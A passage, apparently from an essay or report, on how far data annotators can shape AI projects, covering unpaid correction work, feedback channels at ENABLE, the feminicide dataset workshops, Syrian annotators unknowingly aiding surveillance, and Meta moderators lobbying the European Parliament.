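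However, Moaiad's employer paid him only for the first five hours of each day. A paid meeting would cost the company money, while much of the time it saved would be Moaiad's unpaid time. Companies would still benefit from fewer delays, which Alrayes also blames on poor training, but they have less reason to prevent mistakes as long as annotators correct them for free. Feedback is also harder to organise on platforms where the workers change from one task to the next, because they lack the years of experience with the same client that ENABLE's annotators drew on.

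Longer deliberation is easiest to justify when people disagree about the categories, as they did in the feminicide project. It would waste time on a task like circling tomatoes, where a short answer from the client settles most questions.

### A say over the use of a system

Even an excellent feedback channel may be limited to improving the product. ENABLE's annotators influenced the features of smart-home devices, but Wu does not describe them as having the power to decide which recordings AITech should collect or what else it could do with the recordings. The company also had not made its software for arbitrators, who rank above annotators, accessible to blind people.

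Annotators who influence categories can also help a project they would reject if they understood it. Global Voices' *'I hope this isn't for weapons'* (2025), an article about Syrian data workers, describes a client whose website advertised its technology for drones, including for surveillance. An annotator who didn't know this might make surveillance of her own community more accurate by suggesting a clearer category.

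The feminicide workshops came closer to giving participants a say in how the work would be used. Participants proposed tools and discussed their fears, including that AI could make news stories more alike or insert false information. One hoped the process would teach people enough about reporting to make the AI system unnecessary. Gao and colleagues took that possibility seriously, which was easier because no client was waiting for a product. But they don't describe giving participants a vote or veto, and they are already testing technical methods on the dataset.

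Worker-researchers in the Data Workers' Inquiry have sought influence through politics. Three moderators of Meta's platforms in Germany turned the demands in their podcast into a letter to members of the European Parliament, which Miceli read at a hearing. Lawmakers could respond with rules for the whole industry, but the moderators had no power to change or stop the systems they worked on.
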